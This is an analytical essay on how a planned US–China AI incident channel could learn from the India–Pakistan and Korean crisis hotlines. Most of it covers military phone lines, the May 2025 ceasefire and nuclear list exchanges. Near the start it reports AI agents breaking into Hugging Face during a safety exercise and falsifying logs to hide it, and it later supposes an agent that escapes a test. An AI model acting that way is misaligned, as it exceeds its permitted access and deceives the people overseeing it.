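# Design Lessons for AI Incident Channels from the India–Pakistan and Korean Hotlines

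## What crisis lines do, and the AI channel that the United States and China are building

A hotline is a standing direct link between two governments or their armed forces for urgent messages. Washington and Moscow agreed to build the first one in June 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis had shown how badly they needed a quick way to reach each other. It now carries a secure form of email over satellite and fibre-optic cable, according to *Atlas of Crisis Communications* (Walker and Facini, 2022), a survey of the publicly known lines between nuclear-armed states. The Indian and Pakistani armies have had a line since 1971, and the two Koreas have run theirs since about the same time, with long interruptions.

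In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up an AI incident channel, a link through which one government can promptly tell another about a serious event involving an AI system. Such an event had already happened that July, when nearly 700 AI agents (programs that use an AI model to carry out computer tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. According to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, the agents ran on OpenAI models and falsified logs to try to hide what they were doing.

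Neither government has said publicly who will answer the new channel, what each side must report through it, or how quickly. Anyone who sets up a hotline has to settle these matters, and India, Pakistan and the two Koreas have repeatedly settled and reopened them over half a century.

### Who picks up

Hotlines differ most in whom they connect. A leader-level channel connects heads of government or state, or their immediate offices. US President Bill Clinton and Chinese President Jiang Zemin agreed on one in 1997, but Walker and Facini found no sign that anyone has used it, even after NATO accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. A military-to-military channel connects serving officers or defence ministries. Examples include the line between the Indian and Pakistani Directors General of Military Operations (DGMOs), the senior officers who run each army's operations, and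 the Defense Telephone Link, which the US and Chinese defence ministries agreed on in 2008 and have rarely used.

Foreign ministries have their own lines, including one between India and Pakistan for nuclear incidents. On the Korean peninsula, much of the traffic has gone over liaison lines. Officials staff these telephones and make calls at fixed hours when the line is working.

Choosing who answers the line involves a trade-off. A president can decide almost anything but is hard to reach, and taking or refusing a president's call is itself a political act. A duty officer is available at any hour and probably knows the facts, but can promise only what superiors allow. Liaison officials have even less authority, but they talk to each other regularly.

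Some hotlines are defined by subject as well as by who holds them. The United States has separate cyber and space hotlines with both Russia and China, and the AI channel appears to be another line of this kind. The *Atlas* reports that President Obama used the cyber line to Moscow before the 2016 election to warn Russia against interfering, so a line built for incidents can also carry accusations. An announced line may never come into service. According to the *Atlas*, India and Pakistan agreed on a terrorism hotline after the 2008 attack on Mumbai, but it stalled, and Walker and Facini could not establish that it ever operated.

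### Four jobs

Governments use these links for at least four different purposes.

- Explaining an accident, so that the other side does not take it for an attack. The Indian missile that landed in Pakistan in March 2022 was an accident of this sort.
- Giving notice in advance. Israel and Russia opened a line during the Syrian civil war to communicate about incoming airstrikes.
- Arranging practical matters. American and Russian forces in Syria had a line for coordinating on the ground while both operated in the same contested areas.
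- Ending fighting. By the Indian government's account, a call from Pakistan's DGMO to his Indian counterpart on 10 May 2025 produced the agreement that halted four days of strikes.

Each of these jobs requires something different. Advance notice requires only a notification, which is a message that an event has happened or is about to happen, and the receiver need not reply. Ending a battle requires two people who can give orders. Explaining an accident is awkward because the side that knows most is also the side at fault, and it has to speak before it has finished investigating. As officials have described it so far, the AI channel is mainly for explaining accidents. Their public descriptions don't commit either side to giving advance notice of, say, a risky test.

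### How Washington and Beijing got to a channel

The idea of a U.S.–China emergency line for AI dates to about 2023, when the two governments held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in Woodside, California. President Xi Jinping appeared to want such a line, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The follow-up meeting in Switzerland in 2024 went badly. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* adds that the Americans had sent technical experts, while the Chinese had sent political and foreign-policy officials. The same mismatch could occur just as easily on a telephone line.

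In November 2024, in Peru, the United States and China agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The matter then rested until the spring of 2026, when the US company Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model that people in government and industry saw as an unprecedented cyberweapon. According to the Los Angeles Times, shared alarm over Mythos prompted quiet discussions about reviving the emergency channel before President Trump's visit to China that May. A senior US official said the form of the channel was "yet to be determined". After the visit, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson confirmed only that the two presidents had agreed to a dialogue between governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

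On 20 September, after trade talks in New York with a team led by Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters that the United States had proposed a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. This account comes from LB.ua's *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026), which relayed a report by the German broadcaster DW. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) also placed the exchange within consultations on economic and trade issues.

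### What the two governments announced in September

Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. By Saturday 26 September, both governments had said they would establish a channel for AI-related incidents and speed up separate work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The public therefore has two accounts of the understanding, one from each government.

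The White House and Chinese foreign ministry accounts both include the channel, a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of the technology, and a further exchange by or in November, but they use different names for the forum. The White House called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said that the two leaders had chosen "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to EconoTimes in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

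The difference in wording may mean nothing, since the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. But if the channel is for "SI incidents", a duty officer who doesn't want to send a notice could decide that a less capable model isn't super-intelligent and that an incident involving it is out of scope. The Chinese wording, "AI-related incidents", leaves less room for that.

### November: a speech, a summit and a date

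Bessent described part of the American view on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. He said the purpose was to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, and he confirmed the direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. EconoTimes pointed out that China's public summary had listed neither topic. Bessent said the two countries were still establishing the channel, so it was presumably not yet open.

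Nine days later Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. On AI, Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

The Chinese version was vaguer. The state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff (2026), reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent AI security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks contained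 the military understanding, so for now it rests on one minister's description in a television interview. That gives the officials who must carry it out very little to work from, and the incident channel will need much more.

Meanwhile, the two militaries kept up their contacts. *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that their working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and that naval and air officers held safety talks in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. Officials have described these military contacts and the AI dialogue separately. If an AI agent got into a military network, it is not obvious which of the two would handle the incident.

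The Taiwanese newspaper UDN's report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date of the next round of the AI dialogue and said preparations were continuing within the same trade and economic framework as before. Only UDN gave the day. EconoTimes had found no announced date on 17 November, and the Caixin column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) gave only the month on 24 November.

### What remains undefined

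A working channel needs a trigger, an agreed description of the events that oblige or invite one side to notify the other. There are several candidates so far. Bessent spoke in September of incidents that threaten national security and in November of "serious" ones. The Chinese wording, as reported by Caixin, covers AI-related incidents without specifying how serious they must be, while UDN describes a channel for major emergencies.

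Suppose that an AI agent from an American laboratory strays out of a test, enters a Chinese company's servers, reads some files and leaves. The event is clearly AI-related, but people could disagree about whether it is serious, and a lawyer in Washington could conclude in good faith that it does not threaten anyone's national security. Whether China gets a call depends on which of these wordings is used.

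According to EconoTimes, Bessent said in November that either government would notify the other of a serious incident involving "its" models. That wording fits a laboratory's own runaway agent, but less so a model that anyone can download and that criminals in a third country misuse, because perhaps neither government would regard that model as its own.

Staffing is also undecided. So far the dialogue has been led by a treasury secretary and a vice-premier who otherwise negotiate tariffs. That may have been the quickest way to get an agreement, since they were already talking, but it gives little indication of who would answer a call at night. The lines in Walker and Facini's *Atlas* connect leaders, security advisers, militaries and foreign ministries, or serve a special subject such as space, but none connects finance ministries. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told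 VOA that the job would probably need dedicated technical staff.

Public statements do not cover what either side should do once an alert arrives, according to EconoTimes, including whether to acknowledge it, who may ask questions, and what the sender must answer. The only deadline anyone has mentioned is "promptly", which could mean an hour or a month. It is also hard to decide when the deadline should start, because a government learns of a laboratory's accident only if the laboratory reports it, whereas an army normally knows when it has fired a missile. Triolo therefore thinks both countries would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report accidents.

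### Why look at India, Pakistan and Korea

The record of telephone hotlines between the United States and China is discouraging. The hotlines have also rarely been used, so they offer little evidence about what makes a line work.

India and Pakistan, and the two Koreas, offer more evidence. These governments deeply distrust each other, and their lines have been through repeated crises, changes of leadership and long freezes. Both pairs have also run several kinds of line at once, which allows a rough comparison within a single relationship, such as whether military officers keep calling when the politicians stop speaking. The parts of the record most relevant to an AI channel concern people and institutions, including who staffs the line, whether they talk on quiet days, and whether an angry government cuts it off. These do not depend much on the kind of weapon involved.

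The comparison is weaker in other respects. India and Pakistan share a land border with soldiers on both sides, as do the two Koreas, so there is always something small to discuss, such as a farmer who has wandered across or a burst of firing overnight. The United States and China have no such border, so they would have to find other routine business for an AI channel or operate it without any.

The larger difference is that the other side may not notice an AI incident. Shells and missiles leave craters, and radar often picks them up on the way. The injured party generally knows that something has happened, and a government that stays silent about an accident can expect to be found out. An AI agent may enter a foreign network and leave without anyone there noticing. A notification would then tell the receiver something it did not know, which makes the notification more valuable but also makes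 silence more tempting for the sender. Attribution is harder too, because an agent can run on rented computers almost anywhere, while a missile that crosses from India into Pakistan has few possible sources. Armies have sometimes kept quiet even about accidents that their neighbours could watch on radar, and one should not expect more candour about accidents that nobody else has seen. The South Asian and Korean cases are therefore probably too optimistic a guide to how candid governments would be on an AI channel.

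### How much anyone can know about hotlines

Most hotline calls are secret, and governments choose which ones to disclose. A frustrated caller also has more reason to talk to the press than an official who has just resolved an embarrassing problem. Successful calls leave little trace because a misunderstanding that two colonels clear up in ten minutes does not become an incident that anyone writes about. Even the existence of a line can be hard to establish. Walker and Facini list five India–Pakistan lines and describe the status of four as unknown, unclear or probably obsolete.

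Declassified files would not solve the deeper problem that nobody can observe the same crisis both with and without the hotline. Comparing pairs of countries that have hotlines with pairs that do not doesn't help much either, because governments that are getting on better are more likely both to install a line and to settle their disputes peacefully. The line may therefore be a result of improved relations but get the credit for them.

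Founders Pledge, a non-profit that advises entrepreneurs on charitable giving, reviewed crisis lines in *Call me, maybe?* and found "high uncertainty about their effectiveness and little empirical evidence". It considers the theory clear enough but notes that the most important use, limiting or stopping a war fought with weapons of mass destruction, is untested. It also doubts that existing lines would physically survive such a war. It counts China's repeated failure to answer in crises among the political obstacles and recommends finding out why.

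The review rates the value of creating new hotlines as probably low, since the most dangerous pairs of rivals already have them. This is directly relevant to the AI channel, because the two governments it joins have at least four other lines. However, Founders Pledge was asking where a donor's money would do the most good, and its main concern was catastrophic war. An AI channel could still be worthwhile if it had a trigger and technically competent staff, which the older lines lack. Without those, whatever has kept people from answering the other lines would presumably apply to it too.

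No one can say with confidence how many wars, if any, hotlines have prevented. The record is better on smaller questions that someone designing a channel needs answered anyway, such as whether a call went through on a particular day, who took it, how long the other side waited for an explanation, and what each government did with the line afterwards.

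## Routine contact between India and Pakistan: the weekly military call and the January lists

The Indian army's direct phone to the Pakistani army is in South Block, a government building in New Delhi. A major or a lieutenant colonel is always beside it, according to Singh (2025), in *Encrypted landline at heart of India-Pak talks*. When he lifts the receiver, a phone rings about 700 km away at the Pakistani army's headquarters in Rawalpindi, and a duty officer answers.

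Business Today's *Inside the India-Pakistan DGMO hotline* (2025) describes a fixed, encrypted landline that works only from the DGMOs' offices and that no politician or diplomat may use. The DGMOs don't staff the line themselves. In May 2025, for instance, India's DGMO received a message asking if he was willing to talk, and the conversation followed later. Given his job, a DGMO probably knows what his own units did the night before and can get an order to them quickly.

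Walker and Facini date the line to 1971, which fits Business Today's statement that the armies set it up after that year's war, but the Pakistani news site Nukta gives 1990. Both dates could be right if the armies already had the line and agreed in 1990 to use it regularly. Walker and Facini write that the line had a reputation for being noisy and unreliable, though more recent press reports describe an upgrade to fibre-optic cable.

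Local commanders along the Line of Control (LoC), the de facto border in Kashmir, have their own hotlines for smaller matters. After the 2005 earthquake they used these lines to coordinate relief through five crossing points, and in 2014 they arranged the return of an Indian border guard whom a river had carried into Pakistan. *Resilient Nuclear Crisis Communications* (Sethi, 2024), a short paper by an Indian specialist on nuclear strategy, describes both cases.

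### The Tuesday call

The weekly call between the Indian and Pakistani Directors General of Military Operations (DGMOs) is probably, in most weeks, a call between members of their staffs. The armies are supposed to talk every Tuesday at 10 am, and Open Magazine's *The All-Weather Hotline* calls this routine inviolate, but the DGMOs do not always take part. Indian army sources described the call on Tuesday 26 June 2018 as "directorate level routine talks" and said that the DGMOs had not spoken, according to The Quint's *India, Pakistan military officials talk, no mention of ceasefire*. When the DGMOs did speak around 2017, TRT World's *Pakistani and Indian military commanders trade barbs over border shelling* called the conversation "rare".

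The officers mostly discuss events along the LoC. They also use the line to give notice of military exercises and to sort out accidents. On 23 October 2011, for example, they used it after an Indian army helicopter strayed into Pakistani territory in bad weather.

The weekly calls continued through their hardest test, the Kargil conflict of 1999, when Pakistani troops occupied heights on the Indian side of the LoC and India fought to retake them. The two sides spoke on Tuesdays, or on Wednesday if either had a public holiday. General V.P. Malik, then India's army chief, wrote in his memoir that the army deliberately kept the line open and told the Cabinet committee so.

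Malik found the calls useful as intelligence. Pakistani officers began with what he took to be feigned ignorance of the intrusion. After India started using air power, they spoke of defusing the situation. Once Pakistan had decided to withdraw, the DGMOs used the line to coordinate the withdrawal and later to exchange information about prisoners and the dead. In this case the officers kept calling while their governments were at war, though Malik is writing about his own decision and has good reason to judge it favorably.

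Lieutenant General Anil Bhatt, a former Indian DGMO, told Open Magazine that the system is "not defined in books, but effective in practice". He said India's dealings with China are different because the Chinese army has no equivalent of the DGMO and every conversation needs an interpreter. American and Chinese duty officers would have both problems, so they would need more of the procedure written down.

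The LoC became much more violent between 2016 and 2018 despite regular calls. Carnegie Endowment's *Ceasefire Violations in Kashmir* (2018) describes military press statements reporting the deaths of women and children more and more regularly. In the "rare" call that TRT World reported, Pakistan's DGMO accused Indian troops of deliberately shooting civilians, and Bhatt accused Pakistan of helping militants across the line. Both armies then gave their side to the press. Such calls can still be useful, but officers who expect their words to appear in a statement that evening speak partly for the public and are less likely to admit anything.

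It is unclear whether the Tuesday calls continue in 2026. Open Magazine's description dates from just after the May 2025 fighting, and later reports focus on how that fighting ended. On 3 October 2026 the two governments summoned each other's top diplomats over a border incident the day before. CNA's *India, Pakistan summon top diplomats over border incident* (2026) reports that Pakistan accused Indian forces of killing two unarmed civilians, while India said those involved had crossed illegally. The armies may also have discussed the incident without it being reported, since routine calls seldom make the news.

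### February 2021

On 25 February 2021 the two armies announced in a joint statement that their DGMOs had talked over the hotline and agreed to stop firing along the LoC and in all other sectors. The agreement took effect at midnight on 24–25 February. The armies also committed to using the hotline and meetings between local commanders to deal with any misunderstanding.

The DGMOs had made similar promises before 2021. On 24 December 2013 India's DGMO, Vinod Bhatia, met his counterpart Aamer Riaz on the Pakistani side of the border at Wagah. It was the first such meeting in 14 years, and they committed to a ceasefire. Over lunch they discovered that each man's family came from the other's country, and Riaz later sent Bhatia a box of sweets. In 2018 the DGMOs agreed by phone to implement the 2003 ceasefire "in letter and spirit", according to Scroll.in's *Indian and Pakistani armies agree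 to implement 2003 ceasefire*. Neither promise lasted long, but the 2021 ceasefire was still holding when Sethi wrote in June 2024.

The United States Institute of Peace's *2021 India-Pakistan Ceasefire* (2024) is mostly about why this ceasefire held when others had failed almost at once. Officers in the same two posts used the same line and nearly the same words in 2018 and 2021, with opposite results, so the hotline can't explain the difference. A change in politics is a more plausible explanation. For example, Indian troops had been facing Chinese troops in Ladakh since the spring of 2020, which gave India a reason to want quiet on its other front. The line did give the governments an easy way to act on a decision once they had made it. They needed no summit or treaty, and the agreement took effect as soon as the officers said so.

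### May 2025

Gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir, on 22 April 2025. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement and called for a neutral investigation. India began Operation Sindoor at 1:05 am on 7 May, firing 24 missiles at nine sites over 25 minutes. India said the sites were terrorist camps, while Pakistan said they were civilian.

*How India, Pak Arrived At A Truce* (Jacob, 2025) reports that India's DGMO, Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, called his Pakistani counterpart, Major General Kashif Abdullah, at 1:30 am to tell him what India had struck. Ghai said the Pakistani side "brusquely turned down" the approach and told him that a severe response was inevitable, according to Free Press Journal's *Did attempt to communicate in immediate wake of Operation Sindoor*. Rahul Gandhi, an Indian opposition leader, later accused the government of having warned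 Pakistan in advance, but both Ghai's wording and Jacob's timing indicate that the call came after India launched the missiles.

This notification was presumably meant to limit the fighting by telling Pakistan what India had aimed at. Pakistan replied, but the fighting continued for three more days.

The call that ended the fighting began at 3:35 pm on Saturday 10 May. Ghai and Abdullah agreed to stop all firing and military action on land, in the air and at sea from 5 pm, which left at most 85 minutes for the order to reach every unit on both sides.

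Indian officials have given different accounts of how that call came about. Ghai told reporters the next day that he and his staff were reviewing the previous night's events when Abdullah's message arrived on the hotline, according to The Week's *Hotline message sent to Pak DGMO highlighting violation of May 10 understanding* (2025). India's foreign ministry said on 13 May that the request had reached it at 12:37 pm through the Pakistani High Commission, Pakistan's embassy in India. According to the ministry, Pakistan had at first been unable to connect the hotline "for technical reasons", and the two sides then chose 3:35 pm because Ghai was available at that time. The Wire's *India's First Official Rejection of Trump's Account of the Ceasefire* gives the ministry's timeline, and Greater Kashmir gives it at greater length.

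General Anil Chauhan, who was India's chief of defence staff at the time, gave a different account in August 2026. He said Pakistan had asked for a ceasefire over the DGMO hotline that morning, and India deliberately kept it waiting while further strikes went ahead. India did not accept the truce at 9.30 am, he explained, because it wanted "the victory to be more decisive". Hindustan Times' *'Pakistan asked for ceasefire, we kept them waiting'* (2026) and India TV's *'Pakistan wanted a ceasefire, India kept it waiting'* both carried his remarks. In a later account, reported in Brut's *Operation Sindoor*, he put Pakistan's approach at about 10 am. When the air chief asked whether he should still strike Sargodha, a Pakistani air base, Chauhan said he told him to go ahead.

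Chauhan knew the hotline well. He was India's DGMO at the time of the 2018 call. Still, he was speaking as a retired commander about a war that his government presents as a triumph. According to The Caravan's *A former chief of defence staff’s porous account of Operation Sindoor* (2026), he largely repeated the official version in a lecture that month.

The accounts are consistent if Pakistan tried the hotline in the morning without success and turned to its High Commission at midday. In that case, "technical reasons" may have been a polite way of saying that India did not yet want to take the call, though there may also have been a real fault. The difference matters to anyone designing a hotline because engineers cannot fix a refusal to answer. India took about six hours to agree to talk by Chauhan's first timing, and about three by the foreign ministry's.

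### The calls afterwards

Within hours India accused Pakistan of breaking the ceasefire. A Pakistani military spokesman denied any violation, according to TRT World's *Military officials of India, Pakistan to discuss next steps as ceasefire holds*. On 11 May the Indian army sent a hotline message threatening to respond "fiercely and punitively" to any repeat, and that night was quiet.

The DGMOs had arranged to speak again at noon on 12 May but spoke at about 5 pm. *‘Short, impolite’ chat* (2025), in the Indian magazine The Week, attributes the delay to Pakistan's wish to discuss topics outside the military's mandate. Only The Week gives this reason, and Pakistan might well explain the delay differently. The DGMOs agreed that neither side would fire a single shot and that both would consider reducing troops near the border. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, confirmed to Dawn that they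 had spoken (*Pak-India DGMOs discuss ceasefire in 1st round of talks*, 2025).

After that the two governments' accounts differed. Dar told Pakistan's Senate that the DGMOs had spoken again on 14 May and that the ceasefire now ran until 18 May. India did not respond, according to Daily Excelsior's *DGMOs of Pak, India talked over hotline to discuss ceasefire* (2025). On 18 May the Indian army said that it had no talks scheduled for that day and that the pause in hostilities had "no expiry date", as The Hitavada's *No expiry date for break in hostilities* (2025) reported. A few days into a ceasefire between two nuclear powers, the public could not tell whether it was about to end. The two armies had issued a joint statement in 2021, but in 2025 each government described the calls in its own words. A short agreed text after each call would have prevented this confusion.

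### Who asked, and what Washington did

US President Donald Trump announced the ceasefire, and the State Department called it "US-brokered". Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the two countries would start talks on a broad set of issues at a neutral site. But India's information ministry said the same day that the two countries had worked out the halt in fighting directly and had not decided to hold talks anywhere else, according to Dawn.

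The disagreement went on for months. According to the Indian foreign secretary, Prime Minister Narendra Modi told Trump in a phone call on 17 June that the US had not mediated at any point, and that the two militaries had settled the matter through their existing channels at Pakistan's request. DW reported this account, and the Consulate General of India, San Francisco's *English Translation of Foreign Secretary's statement on the telephone conversation* (2025) gives it in full. Pakistan, however, thanked Washington for facilitating the ceasefire, and its military spokesman insisted at a briefing that Pakistan "never requested a ceasefire", as reported in The Express Tribune's *Pakistan never requested ceasefire* (2025). Ghai, by then no longer DGMO, repeated on the first anniversary that Pakistan had "requested to stop", according to Punjab Kesari's *‘Pakistan requested to stop’* (2026).

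Part of the disagreement is over wording. A message asking whether the other general is willing to talk is not quite a request for a ceasefire, and India itself says it called first, on 7 May. Each government also has an obvious motive for its version. India has long held that the two countries should settle their disputes without outsiders, while Pakistan welcomes outside involvement in Kashmir, and neither wants to be the side that asked to stop.

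None of these statements shows that the DGMOs did anything other than fix the terms at 3:35 pm. They differ on why both governments were ready by then. American pressure may have mattered a lot, and the two countries' national security advisers were also in contact. Indian commanders credit their own strikes. Chauhan said that Pakistan realised it would lose more, and faster, if the fighting continued, and General Upendra Dwivedi, India's army chief during the fighting, pointed to orders that had unsettled Pakistan, according to The Statesman's *Why Pakistan sought a ceasefire during Operation Sindoor*. These explanations are compatible, and public evidence doesn't show how much each mattered.

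### The January lists

India and Pakistan also exchange lists of their nuclear sites on 1 January every year. They do this under an agreement, signed on 31 December 1988, not to attack each other's nuclear installations and facilities. The agreement covers power and research reactors, plants for making fuel, enriching uranium and reprocessing, and stores of radioactive material. The lists give the latitude and longitude of each site so that each side knows what it must not hit. The agreement came into force in 1991, and the governments first exchanged lists on 1 January 1992.

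India and Pakistan have exchanged the lists every January since 1992, including the January after Kargil and the one during the 2001–02 military standoff. Their diplomats hand over the lists at the same time in New Delhi and Islamabad, so neither government has to go first. The exchange on 1 January 2026 was the 35th in a row and the first after the fighting of May 2025. Relations were then about as bad as they had been in decades, and both countries had cut staff at their diplomatic missions after the Pahalgam attack.

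The fixed date and content probably explain much of this persistence. Neither government has to propose the exchange, so neither has to defend a friendly gesture at home. There is no agenda to argue over, and the other side would take a missing list as a deliberate signal. It also helps that the lists may reveal almost nothing. Neither government publishes its list or lets the other inspect the sites, and satellites can presumably see most of the sites anyway.

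For the same reason, the exchange has limited value as communication. Lists exchanged once a year cannot explain a missile in flight, and they did not prevent nuclear rumours in May 2025. At a press briefing on 16 May, Pakistan's foreign ministry had to deny stories of a radiation leak in Pakistan, which its spokesperson called "absurd and preposterous" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Transcript of the Weekly Media Briefing by the Spokesperson*, 2025). The lists showed each military which places were off limits, but a worried public could not use them to find out whether one had been hit.

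### Why it helps to call when nothing is happening

Sethi argues that governments have to use and test their crisis channels regularly, or they will waste time in an emergency looking for the right one. One reason is that phones and cables fail, encryption keys expire and reorganisations move the officers who know the procedure, and nobody notices these problems if the line is never used.

A small calculation, which is the author's arithmetic and not data from any real hotline, gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose that a line fails at random about once a year, that nobody notices until the next test, and that technicians then repair it at once. If T is the time between tests in years, the line works for an average of 1 − e^(−T) years out of every T, so it is broken for a share of the time equal to

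1 − (1 − e^(−T)) / T.

The line is broken about 1% of the time with weekly tests, about 4% with monthly tests, and about 37% with yearly tests. With better equipment that failed only once in five years, the weekly and yearly figures would drop to about 0.2% and 9%.

"Fails" can include staffing faults, such as an empty desk or a duty officer who has never heard of the line, as long as the test requires a person to answer. But the formula assumes that crises don't cause faults, and bombing of bases or attacks on networks can cause them. If the trouble connecting on 10 May 2025 was real, it occurred during a war, on a line that had carried weekly calls for decades. The calculation also doesn't cover a government that hears the phone and chooses not to answer, as North Korea has often done, and more test calls won't fix that.

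Regular calls also keep people in practice. An officer who has reported border firing fifty times knows what his counterpart will ask and how long an answer from Rawalpindi usually takes, so he is more likely to notice when something is unusual. Malik's reading of the Kargil calls depended on this familiarity, because you can only recognise feigned ignorance if you know roughly what the other officer should know.

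A weekly call also makes contact unremarkable. When two governments speak only in emergencies, any call signals an emergency, and the caller must worry about looking frightened or guilty. In a regular call at ten on a Tuesday, an officer can mention a stray helicopter after the usual list of shooting incidents. This may be the most useful feature for an AI incident channel, where the awkward part is admitting to something the other side may not have noticed. It has limits, though, because neither army is known to have used the line when an Indian missile landed in Pakistan in March 2022.

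### Had both governments already decided to stop?

A sceptic could say that the hotline worked on 10 May 2025 only because both governments already wanted to stop, and that they would otherwise have found another way. Much of the evidence supports this. Ghai and Abdullah had the same phone line on 7 May as on 10 May, but the first approach brought a threat and the second a ceasefire. If Chauhan is right, India waited hours to answer Pakistan's request to talk and kept bombing until it was ready. The request also reached New Delhi through the High Commission, so the hotline was not essential for making it. The ceasefires of 2018 and 2021 also support the sceptic's view.

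So the line shortened the time between wanting to stop and stopping, though it did not produce the will to stop. Two governments that are ready for a ceasefire still need an exact hour, agreed wording, and some assurance that the person agreeing to them can control the forces involved. Ghai and Abdullah settled this in one conversation, and fighting was due to end less than an hour and a half later. Foreign ministers working through Washington could presumably have done the same, but more slowly. At the rate of the previous night's strikes, a few more hours might have meant attacks on several more air bases and a number of deaths.

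The line also gave India an acceptable way to reach an agreement. Foreign governments were calling New Delhi throughout the crisis, and according to Jacob, India told them it would talk only through the DGMOs. A government that refuses mediation on principle needs a way to agree to terms directly with its enemy, and a military phone line that had been in routine use for decades provided one. Without it, India would have had to choose between fighting on and publicly accepting terms from a mediator. It might have accepted them despite its objections.

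Kargil is harder for the sceptic to explain away. The officers talked every week throughout the fighting, including well before Pakistan decided to withdraw, and India learned something from the change in their tone.

The objection is weaker against an AI incident channel, whose main job would be to explain accidents. After an accident, neither side has decided to fight, so neither has to be persuaded to stop. The side responsible does have to decide whether to admit what happened. The May 2025 calls offer no evidence about that decision, because both sides already knew about every strike.

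## The lines between Indian and Pakistani leaders and diplomats

A DGMO can stop his army's guns within hours, but only after someone above him decides to stop them. India and Pakistan have agreed on three lines at higher levels. One connects the prime ministers, another connects the foreign secretaries (the civil servants who run the two foreign ministries), and a third was meant for the top officials of the two interior ministries. None has a record comparable to that of the Tuesday call. No call between the prime ministers during the 2019 and 2025 crises is publicly known.

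### The prime ministers' line

The hotline between the two countries' prime ministers seems to have begun in 1989 and been revived in 1997, which would explain why Sethi dates it to 1989 and Walker and Facini to 1997. Inder Kumar Gujral of India and Nawaz Sharif of Pakistan agreed to set up a hotline in May 1997, when they met for 90 minutes in the Maldives in the two countries' first talks for four years, according to Business Standard's *India, Pakistan To Free Prisoners, Set Up Hotline*. They first used it in June, for five or six minutes of mutual assurances. Business Standard's *India And Pakistan Set Up Hotline* (1997) called it the revival of a line that had once connected Rajiv Gandhi and Benazir Bhutto, who were in office together only from December 1988 to December 1989.

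The line had evidently lapsed in between, and it doesn't seem to have become more reliable afterwards. Walker and Facini write that it has gone on and off several times and that its present status is unclear. They also say that it runs through the DGMOs, which is hard to reconcile with Business Today's account of a military phone that no politician may use. Their source is a 1998 newspaper article, so the leaders may have shared the armies' equipment then but not since.

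Specialists who want a leaders' line today speak of establishing one rather than repairing an existing one, which is probably the best available evidence that the old line is defunct.

### The foreign secretaries' line

In June 2004 officials from both countries met in New Delhi to discuss ways of reducing nuclear risks. They agreed to continue the 1998 moratorium on nuclear tests (Kohlmeier 2004, *India, Pakistan Hold Nuclear Talks*) and to set up a "dedicated and secure" hotline between the foreign secretaries. According to Dawn's *Work for strategic stability assured*, the hotline was meant to prevent misunderstandings and reduce risks "relevant to nuclear issues". The officials also agreed to upgrade the DGMO line.

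The sources differ on what became of the foreign secretaries' line:

- Walker and Facini say experts assume that it is obsolete or out of use.
- Stimson Center's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Between India and Pakistan* treats it as a working link that is "yet to be used in a crisis".
- Wheeler, Sooi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Future Nuclear Crisis Scenarios in South Asia through a Responsibility-Based Approach*, recommend in one place that the governments revitalise it and in another that they "fully" establish it.

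If specialists cannot tell whether a nuclear hotline exists, it is fair to doubt that a foreign secretary would use it in an emergency. According to a 2024 paper on Pakistan's experience from the Institute for Security and Technology, the line is unlikely to be effective without trust. In the paper's hypothetical crisis, Pakistan's foreign minister would most likely talk to China's.

### The terrorism line

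As far as anyone can tell, the terrorism line was never set up. On 28 and 29 March 2011 India's home secretary and Pakistan's interior secretary agreed in New Delhi to set up a hotline between their offices for sharing information on terrorist threats in "real time". They also agreed to meet twice a year, according to the *Joint Statement* (2011) from Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

The two sides next met 14 months later. By then India's telecommunications department had suggested technical specifications. The Pakistani side "would examine the technical parameters and revert", according to the *Joint Statement* (2012) from Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Probably neither interior ministry was in a hurry to have the hotline. Threat information is awkward to share with a government you suspect of backing the people who make the threats, and a warning can expose the informant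 who supplied it. Ordinary telephone equipment can't have been the obstacle, since the two armies had been running a line for four decades.

A hotline can easily drift in this way if two governments announce it before settling the equipment, the offices and a start date. The US–China AI channel was at that stage in the autumn of 2026.

### What the leaders did in 1999, 2019 and 2025

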